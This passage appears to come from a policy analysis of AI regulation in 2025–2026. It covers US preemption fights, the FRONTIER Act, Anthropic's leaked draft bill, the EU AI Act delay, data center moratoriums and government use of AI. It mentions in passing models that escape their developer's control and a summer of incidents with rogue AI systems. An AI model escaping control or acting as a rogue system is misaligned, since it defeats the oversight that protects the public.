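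That vote overstates the opposition, since Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. But it shows how AI safety laws can benefit from anger about other issues. Blackburn was defending rules that protect children and singers, and the vote also spared SB 53, which was still a bill.

Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn, through the annual defense bill, and failed. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and told other agencies to withhold some federal funds. A president can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later, so *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) goes too far in saying that the order "neutered" the states. Still, the threat of lawsuits and lost funding may have discouraged some states from legislating. The order also asked for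 a draft national law that would leave in place state rules on child safety and most state rules on data centers.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), unions, consumer groups and House Democrats opposed it almost immediately. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

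Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version in July as the FRONTIER Act, which many safety advocates came to see as the leading bill. It made little progress before the elections. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by mid-September Congress had essentially run out of time to pass a law, although a few senators were still trying. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described the only step Congress might plausibly take before the elections as a "relatively toothless measure" on the electricity costs of AI.

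### Anthropic's draft

On October 16 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would have outside evaluators check the leading companies' models for catastrophic risks. It would also override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois measure, SB 315. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describe how a dangerous model would be stopped under the draft:

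1. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.
2. The department must ask a federal court for an order, and must make its own case whatever the evaluator found.
3. It has to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.
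4. The court decides without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and must weigh the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", points out that it doesn't require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. Another weakness is that evaluators would certify themselves and could take payment from the companies they check. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. An evaluator that fails a model risks losing the customer, so the law would need some penalty for passing a bad model.

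The draft also bars state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks that could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Hashim does say the draft's rules on company security and on AI that automates AI research are better than FRONTIER's.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which he said the text translated existing company proposals for a few congressional offices and left out some things Anthropic wants. Mowshowitz replies that a bill a company circulates becomes the starting point for bargaining, even if the company also wants other things. In December, Dario Amodei said he had not read the text and that his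 team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

Both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act leave state child-safety laws in place. That is sensible policy, but it also removes Blackburn's reason for opposing preemption in 2025. Parents' groups have less reason to fight a bill that overrides only laws about catastrophic risk, and few angry voters are pushing for those laws.

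### Prospects after the midterms

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. Trump can veto any bill, and overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes the threat of a veto will produce a light-touch law.

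A bargain is conceivable, because Trump and the companies want preemption and Democrats want federal duties. But Democrats can also refuse and let the states carry on. Hashim says stronger state laws are imminent. If he is right, Democrats lose little by waiting, and the companies will have more reason to accept a strict national law. Public anger makes state legislators more willing to act against AI companies, which strengthens the Democrats' position even if voters haven't heard of the FRONTIER Act.

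### Why Europe eased its AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, puts its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, decides on loans or helps the police. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026 the Parliament and the national governments agreed to postpone most of them until December 2027, and those for AI built into products until August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models, which are closer to those in SB 53, have applied since August 2025.

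One reason was that the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and several countries had not chosen a regulator. European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission had come to see heavy regulation as a cause of Europe's weak economic growth. American pressure probably played a part too. According to Context, the Commission also proposed letting companies train AI on personal data without asking for consent, if they have what they consider a legitimate interest.

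The delay was easy because, although Europeans tell pollsters they want AI regulated, hardly anyone votes on compliance checks for hiring software. The same agreement added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, after voters had seen in the Grok scandal what such systems do. The EU thus tightened the one part of the law that people were angry about and postponed duties that affect far more people. A delay is better than rules nobody knows how to follow, but people whom faulty hiring software rejects in 2027 will have fewer protections than the EU had promised.

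### Does anger help AI safety?

People who want AI regulated disagree about whether the backlash helps their cause. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation and helps lead the Public First super PACs, told Curi that voters had sent "a clear message that they want rules for AI and data centers". Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and lost his congressional primary, said that AI had made its "official debut" as the biggest issue in American politics.

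Bores exaggerates, given how few voters named AI as their main concern. But his argument doesn't depend on AI being the biggest issue. Legislators who had never thought about AI now need a position on it, and once they have hired staff and held hearings on data centers, acting on dangerous models takes less effort. Curi names two supporters of AI safety, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Matt Little of Minnesota, among those who won or were about to win seats in Congress. Hashim thinks a summer of incidents with rogue AI systems, and warnings from the companies' own employees, had made safety much more prominent by October than it was when FRONTIER first appeared.

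Others think the public is wrong to focus its anger on data centers. Brookings quotes a Vox headline, "Americans don't know how to fight AI. So they're fighting data centers." Turner Lee and West (2026), in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, support holding the companies accountable but argue that pausing construction doesn't achieve this. A town can ban a data center without learning anything about the models that would have run there. Sanders and Schneier want organizers to direct the anger beyond data centers, at lost jobs, damage to journalism and education, and the companies' political power.

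The September measure on electricity costs supports the skeptics. Congress responded to public anger in the easiest way, with a weak bill about the most popular complaint.

Texas offers another example of a rule that did less than its announcement suggested. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals for data centers that wanted to join the state's grid until regulators had audited them (Argus Media, *Texas halts data center approvals, orders audit*, 2026). On September 21 he told the state's environmental regulator to suspend data center permits as well (Enerdata, *Texas (US) freezes data centre permits amid grid and resource concerns*, 2026). Two campaign groups then found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott had ordered a pause (Baddour, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*, 2026). Some may have been routine steps for projects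 already under way, but voters who heard the word "moratorium" would hardly have expected so many.

Partisanship threatens safety laws more than symbolism does. The seven-country experiment found that people on the left and right hold similar views on AI rules, and FRONTIER has sponsors from both parties. Sanders and Schneier note that progressives and Trump voters have resisted data centers together. But Democrats have now won an election partly by attacking Republicans over AI, and Trump calls the backlash a hoax. If Republicans come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, it will be harder to find the votes to override a veto.

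So far, public anger has done more to protect safety laws than to pass them. It helped defeat preemption in 2025 but has not produced a law that lets anyone stop a dangerous model. Carson may be right about the new Congress, which has not yet met.

### Whether moratoriums slow AI or move it

Some safety advocates would welcome data center moratoriums for a different reason, because less computing power could slow progress towards dangerous models. Estimates of the effect vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports on an audit by the research firm SemiAnalysis. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) gives figures from analysts at BloombergNEF, and *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) gives an estimate by the energy analytics firm Orennia. Capacity is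 measured in gigawatts (GW), and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| What the analysts estimated | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that local opposition blocked or delayed in one quarter (Brookings, citing Data Center Watch) | January–March 2026 | 75 projects worth $130 billion |
| Capacity that the Texas grid audit could delay (Patel) | August 2026 | 49.8 GW |
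| Capacity that local moratoriums will probably delay, leaving out the Texas permit pause (Tom's Hardware) | October 2026 | 2.3 GW |
| Planned capacity at new risk after the midterms (Wilden) | November 2026 | 191 GW |

The smallest estimate of the capacity at risk, 2.3 GW, comes from the most careful method. SemiAnalysis checked projects one by one and found about 21 GW planned in areas with moratoriums. Most of it was safe because the ban covered a different site, came after the developer had its permits, or would end before it affected the project. The firm expects 38 GW to open in the United States in 2027, so 2.3 GW is about three weeks of construction at that pace.

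Orennia's 191 GW includes projects that might never have been built anyway. It is nearly as much as the 194 GW of capacity that BloombergNEF expects all American data centers to have by 2035, according to Latitude Media. That forecast is 83% higher than BloombergNEF's December forecast, so the opposition had not persuaded its analysts that the boom was ending.

Not all data center delays are due to protesters. *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) reports that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late. Most of the moratoriums did not exist yet. Developers also struggle to get power and equipment. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traces a widely repeated claim that half of the capacity due in 2026 was delayed or canceled to an article about Chinese electrical parts.

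Texas could slow data center construction nationwide if Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa carries out her promised moratorium, which could last until the legislative session ends in mid-2027. Curi reports that most data centers due in 2027 are already under construction, but that a pause of more than six months would cause long delays in Texas, and that nearly two-thirds of the capacity due nationwide in 2028 could face some delay. If the 41% of 2028 capacity planned for Texas slips by a year and developers build half of it elsewhere, the country would face a real but short slowdown, losing about a fifth of a year's new capacity, or about eleven weeks of building.

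AI itself would slow down less. A company that runs short of computing power can raise its prices or limit its free chatbot and keep training its next model. The owners of the chips meant for Texas would look for somewhere else to use them. Iceotope, which sells cooling equipment for data centers and so has an interest in the question, argues in *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* that blocked investment moves elsewhere. This is plausible for any ban that covers only one town. Moving is harder when many places object at once, and *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reports moratoriums in numerous jurisdictions around the world.

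A slowdown would help safety only if someone used the extra time to work on it, and a moratorium treats careful and reckless AI developers alike. It could also push data centers to countries with weaker oversight. But the moratoriums have already helped residents who wanted a say. *Texas Used to Be 'the Best Place' to Build Data Centers* (Martin, 2026) reports that data center developers in the state now ask communities for permission, which they had rarely needed to do.

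### What governments may do with AI

The state laws that came out of the backlash mostly bind companies, although governments are among the most powerful users of AI. SB 53, for example, covers the developer of a model but not the police force that buys it. The EU's AI Act goes further by restricting police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes and terrorist threats. But it exempts military and national security uses, and many of its safeguards for policing and border control are part of the high-risk rules that the EU has just postponed.

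Border agencies are going ahead with AI. Context reports that Britain planned to use it to speed up asylum decisions during 2026, and to estimate the ages of asylum seekers who say they are under 18 by analysing their faces. If the software were as accurate as the best program in the American visa-photo tests, it would mistake nearly half of 17-year-olds for adults. Many refugees have no papers to correct such a mistake, whereas a teenager whose age Instagram gets wrong can upload a passport. Trump has expanded the use of facial recognition and other AI tools in immigration enforcement.

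Rules on developers can also give a government more access to their models. The AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it. Officials need some access because they can't judge whether a model is dangerous without examining it. But a spy agency would be as interested as a safety regulator in a report that explains how a model breaks into computer networks.

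The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a government can use its power over an AI company. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The administration labeled Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain and told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Anthropic sued. If an official could also have blocked a model on safety grounds without going to court, that official would have had another way to punish the refusal.

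That makes some features of Anthropic's draft look more reasonable. Requiring the government to convince a judge is a sound protection against officials who misuse safety powers, though the draft's test is too one-sided. A better law might let officials stop a model for a few days in an emergency, then make them justify the decision in court, where the judge would weigh the danger to the public as well as the cost to the company. It could also bar the agency that receives safety reports from sharing them with police or intelligence services, except to prevent an attack.
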